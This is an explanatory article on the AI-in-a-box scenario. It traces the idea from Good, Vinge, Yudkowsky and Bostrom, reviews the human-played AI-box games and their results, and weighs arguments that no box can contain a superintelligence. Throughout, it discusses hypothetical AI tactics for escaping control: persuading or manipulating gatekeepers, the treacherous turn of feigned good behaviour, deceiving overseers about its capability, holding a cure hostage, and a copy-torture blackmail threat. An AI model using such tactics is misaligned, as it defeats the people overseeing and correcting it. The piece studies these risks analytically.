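# The AI-in-a-Box Scenario: Whether a Superintelligent System Could Talk Its Way Out of Human Control, and Whether Control Ends at a Threshold

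## What the scenario says and what it assumes

The AI-in-a-box scenario is a thought experiment about whether people could keep control of a machine much more intelligent than themselves by cutting it off from the world. In the scenario, developers have built a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including influencing people. They do not yet trust it, so they run it on sealed hardware with no network connection and no machinery attached. The system can communicate only through a text channel to a single human operator, who has the power to let it out. The operator is quite sure of refusing before they talk, but opens the box at the end of the conversation.

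In this literature, a box is any arrangement that cuts an AI system off from the world except for a few controlled channels. Containment is the practice of keeping a system inside such limits through technical measures and rules for staff, and the gatekeeper is the person who can release the system or expand what it is allowed to do. Developers already use a more modest version of the box called a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which they run a model under test or in training. The worry is that the system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers or users did not intend, and that releasing it would lead to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop it, temporarily or permanently.

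### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the kind of machine the scenario assumes, but not its confinement in a box. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. It would surpass any person at every intellectual activity, and since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than itself. It would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is odd because it relies on the machine to explain how people can control it.

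Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, addressed the point that Good had passed over. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman systems safely by confining them, physically or with rules, and examining their results. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that five years for the prisoner pass in under three minutes for the masters. Over some years, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free, even without any special insight. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for minds that are only faster than a human's. He expected a mind of a different quality to be stranger still, since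 a dog's mind run very fast might never arrive at a human thought.

The scenario got its familiar form on internet mailing lists. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a post to the Extropians list, opens with a dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping the AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that a mind well beyond the human level would simply talk its way out, because "Humans are not secure." Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had already played the boxed machine against two volunteers in the first AI-box games. When asked what such games could prove, he replied in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that they were aimed at people who planned to build an AI and keep it boxed until it convinced them that it was "Friendly", or reliably benevolent.

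Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularized the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a summary of its chapter on control for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher distinguishes two kinds of box that Bostrom considered. A physical box takes away the machine's means of acting on the world, and could even include shielding against radio waves that the machine might generate with its own circuits. An informational box restricts what goes in and out, at the extreme to typed questions and yes-or-no answers. Bostrom doubted both, partly because people would still interact with the machine and could be manipulated.

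Bostrom also described a release in which a system's good behavior, rather than any argument, persuades people to let it out. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, he imagines researchers who raise a system's intelligence little by little in a sandbox, find it better behaved at each step, and release it because of that record. The system cooperated while it was weak, but it starts to act on its own goals once it is strong enough, a change Bostrom called the "treacherous turn."

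### Four assumptions that can fail separately

The scenario rests on at least four separate assumptions: that the system wants to get out, that it can model its operator, that the operator has the power to release it, and that nobody can undo the release.

"Wants out" here means only that the system's goals are better served outside the box than inside. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, gave the usual reason for expecting this. An agent that aims to make as many paperclips as possible would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Most other final goals would give an agent the same reason if it is capable enough. A system without such a goal will not use the channel to get free, so the gatekeeper's firmness hardly matters. But a gatekeeper may still release a system that never asked, because it would be more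 useful outside, and the system may then do harm by accident. The gatekeeper also cannot easily find out that the system has no wish to leave, because on Bostrom's account a harmless system and a patient hostile one look alike in the sandbox.

High intelligence in other fields does not guarantee the ability to model the operator. *Superintelligence 8*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that a system trying to take control might have, alongside hacking, strategy and others. The notes add that AI systems may differ widely in which of these they have, though one that is very good at AI research might build itself the rest. A system that excelled at proving theorems but did not understand people would be unable to persuade its operator to release it, so containing it would be a problem of ordinary computer security.

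Colin Hales (2002), in *RE: AI-Box Experiments*, argued to Yudkowsky that a machine that understood its jailer well enough to talk its way out could only have learned that from the world, so it would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but added that people would then propose a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or would train the system with outside exposure and box it afterwards. Hales's objection was a good one in 2002, but it is much weaker now because developers do something close to the second option. They train language models on an enormous body of human writing and then run them in sandboxes.

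The scenario assumes that the gatekeeper has the power to release the system. In Yudkowsky's protocol for the games, the gatekeeper decides alone and has both the social right and the physical means to do so. Yudkowsky treated whether a machine could get out by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone" as a different question. If a committee has the power instead, the system must persuade several people who can compare notes. If nobody has it, the system can still persuade a gatekeeper to carry something out of the box, such as a design for a machine that somebody then builds. Such gifts did not count as a win under the protocol, though Yudkowsky granted that a real AI could obviously use them to escape. Vinge's "helpful advice" works in the same way.

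A stricter box therefore does not settle the matter at once. The obvious stricter box is an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. In *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong judged oracles strictly safer than general AI systems but still not particularly safe, since people remain open to traps and social engineering, or may come to depend on the answers. Closing every such route would require a box with no output, which nobody would pay to run.

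The claim that release is final has drawn blunt objections. *Superintelligence 13*, from the same reading group, reports two. The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had given too little thought to simple ways of pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to keep changing faulty programs, as they always have, and found it hard to see how a system would come to lock them out. Bostrom's answer, in the interview about paperclips, is that a superintelligent agent at large would foresee an attempt to shut it down and prepare for it. He adds that an off-switch on the back of every human neck would not have helped the other great apes much. A commenter in the reading group thought people could stop a runaway system by switching off all computers and networks for days, but that millions would die as a result.

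The scenario's stakes come almost entirely from the last assumption, that release is irreversible. If release can be reversed, staff can respond to a persuaded gatekeeper by shutting the system down, working out what went wrong and changing the rules, so no single conversation decides the outcome. The scenario's plausibility comes mostly from the assumption about modelling the operator. Someone could accept that a machine might talk a person into nearly anything and still think that people could stop it by cutting the power.

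### When the gatekeeper might be right

The people Yudkowsky was answering wanted to keep the machine in the box only until they were convinced it was safe. So a release is not in itself a failure of containment, and it matters how the gatekeeper was convinced.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, treats persuasion as influence that, unlike coercion, works through a person's thinking and decisions. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which changes someone's mind with true statements and sound reasons, from manipulation, which changes someone's mind or behavior through deception, pressure or the exploitation of weaknesses. Google DeepMind (2026) illustrates the difference with medical advice. One AI model helps a person by providing the facts needed for a well-informed decision about treatment, while another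 uses fear to push the person into a harmful, ill-informed decision.

Those two cases are easy to tell apart because the reader knows how each ends, but the border is much less clear in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised March 2026), most theories treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each has trouble with some ordinary case. Defining manipulation as hidden influence, for example, leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which the victim can hardly fail to notice. Someone can also manipulate with accurate information by choosing which facts to present, so a gatekeeper who finds every sentence true has not ruled out manipulation.

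A further difficulty is that an argument for release is evidence of safety only to the extent that a safe system is more likely to make it than an unsafe one. Suppose the gatekeeper is 90 percent sure that the system is safe, and the system then makes a superb case for its own release. If a safe system and a misaligned one were equally likely to produce that case, the gatekeeper should still be 90 percent sure afterwards. The same holds for months of good behaviour in a sandbox, which is the trap in Bostrom's story.

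A gatekeeper can check some claims without trusting the system, for example by verifying a mathematical proof or testing a drug. But the most important claim for deciding whether to release the system is about its own goals, and the scenario assumes that the gatekeeper cannot check that claim independently. Yudkowsky's protocol even lets the person playing the AI dictate what the gatekeeper finds when inspecting the source code, on the ground that an advanced enough system could falsify that too. This is a strong assumption, because any inspection method that the system could not falsify would give the gatekeeper evidence besides the conversation.

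### Three scales

Many kinds of system fall between a weak program that somebody checks at every step and a superintelligence in a box, and three scales describe them better than a single line from "safe" to "dangerous". Capability is what a system can do, and how well. Freedom to act is what it can affect, and whether anybody checks first. In supervised operation, people check a system's actions and can stop or reverse them in time. In unsupervised operation, the actions take effect without a human check that could stop them. The human ability to correct is whether people can notice a problem, stop it and repair the result. The third system in the table is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

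| System | Capability | Freedom to act | Human ability to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | One narrow task | Sorts every message unsupervised and does nothing else | Nearly complete: a user can recover a lost message, and an administrator can replace the filter |
| Chatbot | Broad but uneven | Words only; the reader decides what to do with them | High for the program, lower for a belief that a reader has already taken from it |
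| Coding agent of 2026 | Expert at much software work | Edits files and runs programs, supervised or not as its user chooses | High where earlier versions of the code survive, low for a deleted database with no backup |
| Boxed superintelligence | Beyond the best humans at nearly everything | Text to one person | Complete on paper while the box is shut; none after release, by assumption |

The spam filter has more freedom to act than the superintelligence because it makes thousands of small decisions a day that nobody looks at. The coding agent's freedom depends on how it is deployed. The same model, with the same capability, can wait for approval of each command in one office and run all night without approval in another. People's ability to correct a system can also fall while its capability stays the same. Bostrom pointed out that systems with no will and no ability to plan can be hard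 to switch off, and gave the internet as an example. Armstrong's oracle, which can only answer questions, might become just as hard to switch off once enough people depended on its answers.

The boxed superintelligence is at the top of the first scale, capability, and close to the bottom of the second, freedom to act. In the scenario, this position is unstable because a capable enough system can use a text channel to persuade its gatekeeper to give it freedom to act, after which people can no longer correct it. The four views examined in the following sections differ on whether greater capability does lead to more freedom to act and less correction, and on whether this happens gradually or at a threshold past which people cannot regain control.

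One view is that no box can hold a superintelligence, because any channel that makes the system useful also gives it a way out. A second is that a box works up to some level of capability, and that people can get a good deal of valuable work from systems below that level. A third is that the box is irrelevant, because people will hand over control step by step, for convenience and profit, without any escape. A fourth is that the scenario is wrong about both intelligence and persuasion, because it assumes a clever machine would have a power over human minds that intelligence does not give it.

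## Games in which a person plays the boxed AI

Much of the disagreement among these four views is about whether talk alone could make a determined gatekeeper open the box. Nobody can yet test that with a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky had a person play its part. In the AI-box game, one player plays the boxed system, the other plays the gatekeeper, and they type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to release the system before the time is up, and otherwise the gatekeeper wins.

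### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. On a web page about the game from that year, Yudkowsky gives the stakes as $10 and $20, which he would pay if the gatekeeper held out. The gatekeepers risked no money. Both released him. McFadzean knew that Russell had given in but did not think it proved much. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled McFadzean saying before the game that he could not imagine anything even a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human ability, could say to get out.

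The 2002 page lists only those two games, both of which Yudkowsky won. The 2008 essay adds three more. People had started offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first of these games, lost the next two and then stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. In total, he won three of five games. He has never explained how he won, except to say that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

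Yudkowsky's accounts of the wager conflict. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a footnote in which he recalls betting "their $20 against my $0" and adds that the gatekeeper paid. Under the 2002 terms, Yudkowsky stood to lose $20 and the gatekeeper had nothing to pay. The incentive is the same in both versions, since refusing leaves the gatekeeper $20 better off than giving in. But the discrepancy matters because there is no public transcript, so the players' recollections are nearly all the evidence. The footnote also leaves out the two losses. The supplement depends little on the game, because its main argument is that any output useful enough to want is already influence on the world.

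### Whom the rules favor

Yudkowsky wrote the protocol after the second game. In the first two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. He says he followed the AI player's rules voluntarily in both games, and that he wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

The rules favor the gatekeeper, who may resist with logic or illogic, step out of character, or refuse to be convinced, and does not have to answer any argument. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything outside the fiction. The gatekeeper also settles any dispute about the rules and must announce any release publicly. When a member of the mailing list objected that the AI player might cheat, Yudkowsky replied that no cheating could produce a win without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting that consent would itself show something.

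Only a deliberate release counts, so the AI player cannot win by giving the gatekeeper a gift or tricking them into typing the words that release it. This rule makes the gatekeeper's record look better than it should. In one later game, the AI player lost after two hours and 20 minutes to a gatekeeper who met every proposal with bureaucratic delay. Under the protocol, the fictional system was still in its box, even though the gatekeeper had by then given it access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had released into the atmosphere nanobots it had designed.

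Other rules help the AI player, who decides the result of every test and can also decide how the system came to be built. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer or a week to think, the AI player can say that the cure has been provided or that the week has passed. The gatekeeper may not stop talking before the time is up, consult real friends, insist on a committee, or arrange to destroy the hardware the moment the system argues for its freedom. A real laboratory would probably start with several of those safeguards. Yudkowsky left them out to test only the claim that text on a screen cannot persuade someone who has already decided to keep the AI in the box. He suggested committees of gatekeepers as a variant for others to try.

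When another list member proposed running the game as a role-play with an audience, Yudkowsky was interested but asked people to label the results as role-play. He wrote that a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, but that the experiment did not have to, since finding that the AI player had no chance would have been a valid result.

The AI player's control over the facts has drawn the sharpest criticism. In *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a LessWrong forum user called Timwi argued that the AI player can win within seconds by announcing a text so well fitted to the gatekeeper's brain that reading it compels a release. Under the rules, that text then exists. One reader answered that the AI player should be able to declare only what both players agree a real system could provide. The protocol already prevents the instant win, though, because the gatekeeper does not have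 to care about the facts the AI player dictates. Even if the text exists in the story, the person playing the gatekeeper can still refuse to release the AI.

A less obvious problem with the rule is that it lets the AI player invent evidence that the system is safe. A reader of the 2008 essay expected to lose as gatekeeper for this reason. A gatekeeper who plays along honestly might be right, within the story, to open the box, but that release would be poor evidence that talk alone can overcome a firm refusal.

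### What happened when others played

The fullest reports by anyone else come from a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost a first game as the AI player in January 2013. That September, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage announced two wins, one as an AI player who escaped and one as a gatekeeper who talked the AI player into conceding.

The gatekeeper who released the AI was called SoundLogic and played under stricter rules than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's protocol lets a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it, or browse other websites during the game, but Tuxedage banned both. When a reader later asked whether SoundLogic stood by the decision, SoundLogic gave it a fair bit of thought, said no, and described going through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. That sounds more like manipulation than rational persuasion, although people also regret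 decisions they made for good reasons. If a release can be undone, second thoughts like SoundLogic's are enough for people to put the AI back in the box.

Tuxedage then played two games for money and lost both. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play, and the price of losing was $750. The first, Alexei, won after two and a half hours under an amended rule that let the gatekeeper, instead of the AI player, decide the facts of the story. The second, an anonymous player, held out for five hours. Before the games, Tuxedage estimated a 90 percent chance of beating Alexei and an 85 percent chance of beating the anonymous player. The gatekeepers put those chances at 2 percent and below 1 percent. Both said afterwards that they had come close to giving in, and they now gave Tuxedage an 80 or 90 percent chance against an average person. Nobody has tested those later estimates. Tuxedage wrote, "I'm not sure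 what this proves", and later won one more game. The posted record of three wins and three losses includes the game as gatekeeper, so Tuxedage won two games and lost three as the AI player.

A more recent gatekeeper, the LessWrong user datawitch, at first thought the game was not worth playing because losing was impossible. datawitch had always believed that a superintelligence could talk its way out, but was sure that a person of roughly datawitch's own ability could not. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* (2024), datawitch reports releasing the AI, played by a housemate called Ra, after about four hours of typing from separate rooms, with no money at stake.

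| Playing the AI | Games | Money at stake | Releases | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | $10 and $20 | 2 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | Up to thousands of dollars | 1 | 2 |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | 5 | $300 to play and $750 on a loss, in two of the games | 2 | 3 |
| Ra, 2024 | 1 | None | 1 | 0 |

The AI was released in six of these eleven games, but that is a poor guide to how often gatekeepers give in, because people are more likely to write up a surprising result. One reader of datawitch's report had won as a gatekeeper and wondered how many others never mention such "predictable" wins. Another had won "with ease" in about 2015. A third offered to play anyone as gatekeeper, staking $10,000 against their opponent's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. An AI player who won more than one game in eleven would profit from that bet on average, so it would be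 an excellent offer if AI players won half the time.

Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that a great many games had been played, but only two people, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, were known to have won as the AI. The record may be missing wins by the AI as well as losses. One reader replied that they remembered a series in which all but one of the gatekeepers had given in, though they called their memory extremely fallible.

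### How much a release proves

On his own page, Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Much of the weakness comes from the secrecy rule, under which the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky defended the rule by predicting how people would respond to a transcript: "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that." His defense has some merit, since a different gatekeeper would have faced a different conversation. datawitch's reason for secrecy is that both players say things they would not want strangers to read. A gatekeeper who expects an audience also has more reason to refuse to release the AI.

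When the log is private, outsiders cannot tell whether the gatekeeper was really persuaded. A commenter on datawitch's report pointed out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe, or agreed to report a release because a public defeat would make people take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone, and his two expensive losses suggest that he did not arrange his results in advance, but a gatekeeper could still have given in to help the cause. The commenter suggested having a trusted third party read the log and answer a few questions about it. Tuxedage had already done something similar by having outside readers check the logs of the SoundLogic game and the anonymous gatekeeper's win, and they confirmed that the players had followed the rules. The objection is therefore stronger against Yudkowsky's games than against these two.

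The gatekeepers were also an unusual group. In 2002 Yudkowsky played only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine losing. That made sense for changing their minds, but not for learning about anyone else. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* (2023) argues that people who think a lot about strange AI scenarios, and who pride themselves on changing their minds in response to good arguments, are the wrong people to guard the box. It suggests that Yudkowsky would be unlikely to talk a prison guard into releasing him in a few hours. One commenter replied that prisoners have little to offer and that a guard who frees one is almost certain to suffer for it. Another answered that a laboratory employee might face arrest too, but that in the game the AI player can declare that there will be no arrest.

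The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage came to a similar view of what the job requires, and thought the necessary skills had little to do with most forms of intelligence. So a laboratory could probably choose better gatekeepers than the ones in these games. But a guard whom no argument can persuade would also refuse to release a safe system, even if there were good evidence that it was safe. Choosing such guards means giving up the plan of boxing a system only until it has proved safe.

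The stakes may also have affected the results. Two days after Yudkowsky announced his first two wins, the programmer Hal Finney asked on the mailing list what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed that other people question gatekeepers in public before a game, so that everyone could see how committed they were. Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in the third game, later wrote that he had meant to be indifferent to the money and had wanted to see the methods. He suspected that the two gatekeepers who refused to release Yudkowsky cared more about their money. That fits the record, but five games are too few to establish it. Yudkowsky's later opponents also differed from the first two in being curious rather than convinced.

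Raising the bet does not make the game realistic either. A player with $5,000 at stake has a reason to refuse even if persuaded that release is the right decision in the story. A real gatekeeper would have far more to fear from a release, and perhaps far more to gain if the system could cure a disease.

One of the two main replies from the game's defenders is that the AI player is badly handicapped. The player is no smarter than the gatekeeper and has only hours to work, whereas a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for as long as the job lasted. That is true, but the AI player can also dictate the facts more freely than any real system could. Ra also had the advantage of knowing datawitch well, though datawitch thinks a system that had read years of a person's private messages would know them just as well.

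The other reply is that a single genuine release is enough to refute the claim that nobody with a firm resolve could ever give in to text. It should also make anyone as certain as McFadzean or datawitch less sure. It does not refute the more modest claim that most well-chosen gatekeepers would hold out, or that two of them together would. For a dangerous enough system, though, "most" may be too few. If each conversation independently has a 1 percent chance of ending in release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations is about 63 percent. The games cannot show the true rate, and controlled experiments on persuasion are better evidence of how far conversation moves people.

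### A box that allows one sentence

Whatever the tally of the games, the best argument to come out of them is that people who cannot think of an argument that would convince them have not shown that none exists. Yudkowsky made this point in the 2008 essay, and Alexei came to the same conclusion after nearly losing. A genuine release shows that a human could find a way to persuade that gatekeeper, while a refusal shows only that one player did not find one in the time available.

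Some boxes, however, may have no way out for the AI to find. Yudkowsky later proposed a harder variant in which the gatekeeper can end the game at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED" and has told friends they will do so as soon as it starts. The AI player can prepare one sentence to send before then. Yudkowsky had not played this version, but he thought he had a decent chance against someone who believed they could hold a superhuman AI, if the stakes were large enough to make him play again.

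A reader looked up the length limit for a chat message, found that it was about four tweets, and thought this might be too short for superintelligence to help enough. The reader argued that some messages must be too short, since even the best single character would hardly convince anyone of anything. A superintelligence can choose better than a person among the messages that fit, but this makes no difference if none of them would work on the gatekeeper. Nobody knows how much text, between one character and two hours of chat, is needed before something would work. The reader expected that the most likely way to lose would be to let the conversation run on out of curiosity about what the opponent might say next.

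## The view that no box holds a superintelligence

People who think that no box can hold a superintelligence start from a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A channel of one character may be too narrow for any machine to escape through, but nobody would build a superintelligence to get one character out of it. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* together, grant that developers could bury the computers in a dozen meters of concrete and let nobody near them. The machine would then do no harm, but it would also cure no diseases and invent nothing.

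The philosopher David Chalmers reached a similar conclusion in 2010 by trying to describe a perfect box. The system would live in a simulated world whose laws gave it no way to act on the real one, and researchers would study it from outside before deciding whether to trust it. But studying the system lets information out, and that information can change what the researchers do next. Only a box that nobody looked into would leak nothing, and there would be no point in running a system inside it. The researchers would also have to keep information from getting in, because a system that had read enough human writing could work out how they would react.

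Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a more secure box. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) claims only that the protocol "might delay" the harm. His essay *The AI containment problem* traces the question back to Butler Lampson, who asked in 1973 how to stop a program from leaking data. Lampson separated the channels that a designer intends, such as a text terminal, from covert ones that nobody planned, such as the noise of a cooling fan. Engineers can look for covert channels and close them, but the case against boxes is mostly about the intended channel, which they cannot close without making the machine useless.

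People who hold this view disagree about how long a box would last. Yampolskiy thinks long-term confinement is unlikely but hopes it can give researchers a little more time. Bostrom, quoted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), thought it was useful to limit a system early in its development, but he did not expect to keep a superintelligent "genie" in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time."

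### Three arguments

The oldest argument is that a box is only as secure as the people who run it.

1. A useful box has at least one person who reads the system's output and can release the system.
2. Others can change a person's beliefs and decisions in ways that the person neither understands nor notices.
3. A superintelligence with a reason to leave would be far better than any human at finding such ways.
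4. So a superintelligence with a reason to leave will get its gatekeeper to release it.

Yudkowsky defends the third premise in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was formerly the Singularity Institute.) Someone in the thirteenth century who saw correct plans for an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody then knew. Yudkowsky thinks people understand their own minds about as poorly, and cites optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis as signs of this. A gatekeeper might therefore see the system's whole strategy and still not know why it worked.

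A system may even learn, without aiming to, where people go wrong. Developers train systems partly on human ratings, and Yudkowsky points out that raters make regular, predictable errors. A system that learns to predict the ratings therefore learns the errors too. Bostrom calls social manipulation a "superpower", and the notes in *Superintelligence 8* explain that this depends on how a system compares with the other agents around it, so it doesn't need absolute mastery of the human mind. The notes add that the skill could also be useful after an escape, since a system at large could still need people's support.

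The examples from psychology do not quite establish the premise. Two equal lines can look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal, but that person can still measure them and act on the measurement. A gatekeeper has to control an action, and none of Yudkowsky's examples shows text making a determined person take a particular action. The games described earlier come closer, because some gatekeepers did release a human player. Yudkowsky is surely right that people cannot list weaknesses they do not know about, but that leaves the third premise as a guess about how many there are and whether an AI could exploit them through text. He also grants that a superintelligence might fail to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe, and that boxing can work on "relatively weak AGIs," though he does not say how weak.

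A different argument relies on arithmetic more than on psychology.

1. To keep the system in, gatekeepers must resist every attempt, but the system needs only one success.
2. Every attempt has some chance of success, however small.
3. The system can go on trying for as long as people go on using it.
4. So the chance that it is still inside falls toward zero.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the box survives n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, however small p is. But attempts on the same person are hardly independent. Suppose that one gatekeeper in a hundred would give in to the system at the first attempt and the other ninety-nine would never give in. A hundred conversations with one randomly chosen gatekeeper then carry a 1 percent risk of release, while one conversation with each of a hundred randomly chosen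 gatekeepers carries the 63 percent risk of the earlier example. A laboratory that rotates its gatekeepers to keep them fresh could therefore be increasing the risk of release.

The second premise also needs to be more precise, because the total risk may stay low if the chance of success keeps falling. If the first attempt has a 1 percent chance and each later attempt has half the chance of the one before, the total risk stays below 2 percent no matter how many attempts there are. Gatekeepers who learn from each conversation might reduce the chance in roughly this way, though the system would be learning too.

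The staff may also notice a failed attempt and shut the system down for good. Suppose each attempt leads to release with probability p, leads to such a shutdown with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that the system eventually gets out is then p/(p + q). With a 1 percent chance of release and a 10 percent chance of shutdown, that is about 9 percent, which is bad but far from certain. Escape is nearly certain only if the attempts look like ordinary help, so that q is close to zero. Yudkowsky expects such attempts. In the MIRI list, he holds that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, even about how intelligent it is.

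A laboratory also can't easily measure these probabilities in advance. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, relays the warning that people may get several tries at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest, which is controlling a superintelligence that improves itself. Any estimate of p would have to come from weaker systems.

The remaining argument does not need the gatekeeper to give in at all.

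1. People build a superintelligence to get results that they could not reach themselves.
2. To get those results, somebody has to act on what the system tells them.
3. Because the results are beyond human ability, that person will carry out steps without fully understanding them.
4. A system whose instructions people carry out without understanding them acts on the world through those people.
5. So a superintelligence that people use for its purpose is already acting on the world, whether or not anybody has released it.

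Yudkowsky and Soares call the person Alice. The system may talk only to her, and its makers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. Alice has to do many things she does not fully understand, because she is helping to build something no human could have built alone. At that point the system can act in the physical world through her. According to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, people often mistake this argument for the claim that a smart enough AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. Yudkowsky and Soares think it likely could, but the system does not need to manipulate Alice, because doing these things is already her job.

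This is the best of the three arguments, because it would hold even if every gatekeeper were incorruptible. Its weak point is the third premise, since people can check some results that they could never have found, such as a mathematical proof. Many other useful results are harder to check fully. Engineers can test whether a new material is as strong as the system predicted, but the test does not show that the material has no other effects.

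Yudkowsky replies that checkable results will not be enough. He holds that no output people could check beforehand would achieve what he calls a pivotal act, an action large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. He asserts this more than he proves it. Requiring a pivotal act also sets a very high bar for usefulness. A laboratory that wanted only proofs from its machine might be able to ensure that Alice's understanding kept pace with her actions, and the proofs would still be valuable.

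### Reasons a boxed system could give

If the system does try persuasion, some of its reasons might be good. The most obvious is that the box prevents a benefit. The system may be able to cure a disease, but only with a laboratory and a network connection, and people are dying in the meantime. If that is true, it is a sound reason to consider release, though seldom a sufficient one. Let s be the probability that the system is safe, B the gain from releasing a safe system and L the loss from releasing a misaligned one. The expected gain from release exceeds the expected loss only if sB is greater than (1 − s)L, so the odds of safety must be better than L to B. If the loss would be a thousand times the gain, the gatekeeper has to be more than 99.9 percent sure that the system is safe. A moving and accurate account of the patients may raise the gatekeeper's estimate of B, but it does not change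 s.

It also matters whether the system could provide the cure from inside the box. If it can't, it is describing a real drawback of containment. But a system that could type out the cure today and withholds it until somebody opens the box is holding the patients to ransom.

A system might instead claim a moral right to freedom, telling the gatekeeper that it has experiences, suffers in confinement and has done nothing wrong. If this is true, the gatekeeper has a moral reason to help the system, though perhaps not to release it. People accept quarantine for travelers who may carry a dangerous disease, even though those travelers have done nothing wrong either. The travelers can fairly demand decent conditions and a fair test for getting out, and a gatekeeper can offer a system both without opening the box. The plea is also weak evidence that the system feels anything, because a system trained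 on human texts could produce it either way. A system that makes the plea only because the gatekeeper is soft-hearted is manipulating the gatekeeper.

The system could also make threats. The best-known example is a puzzle that Stuart Armstrong posted in February 2010 under the title "The AI in a box boxes you", which LessWrong's *AI boxing containment* lists among its references. The system says that, unless the gatekeeper releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of the gatekeeper, put each through the last five minutes exactly as the gatekeeper lived them, and torture the copies that refuse to release it. Then it asks how sure the gatekeeper is of being outside the box. If there are N copies and nobody can tell a copy from the original, the chance of being the original is 1/(N + 1), or about one in a million for a million copies. Vice's *The superintelligent AI says you're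 just a daydream* rightly describes this as blackmail.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not make release the right choice. A copy has no real box to open, so only the original's decision affects the rest of the world. If the original and the copies all decide alike, the gatekeeper is choosing between keeping the box shut while copies suffer inside it and releasing a torturer into the world. A gatekeeper who cares only about themselves might give in, but the threat shows what kind of system this is, which gives anyone who cares about other people an excellent reason to switch it off.

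The threat also works only against people who give in to threats. A system that understood the gatekeeper well enough to copy them would know beforehand whether they would give in, and would gain nothing by threatening them if they wouldn't. It could try to avoid this problem by committing itself to the torture whatever the gatekeeper does, but it would still have to convince the gatekeeper that it had done so. A machine that knows a person only from typed conversation hardly has enough information to copy their brain. A gatekeeper who did believe the threat would have a real reason to comply, as anyone does at gunpoint. But the threat would still be pressure, and evidence that releasing the system would be unsafe.

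Trust earned over time is the most respectable reason to let a system out, but it is also how the system gets out in Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn. A clean record is stronger evidence of safety the more often a misaligned system would have slipped. If a gatekeeper starts out 90 percent sure that the system is safe, and a misaligned system would have a 5 percent chance of giving itself away each month, the gatekeeper should be about 94 percent sure after a faultless year and about 99.5 percent sure after five. Yudkowsky's warning about visible outputs amounts to the claim that a superintelligence would hardly ever slip, which would make a clean record almost no evidence of safety. Good behavior is a fair reason for trust if the system behaves well because it is safe, but it is manipulation if the system behaves well in order to get out.

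### A proof that no program can recognize every harmful program

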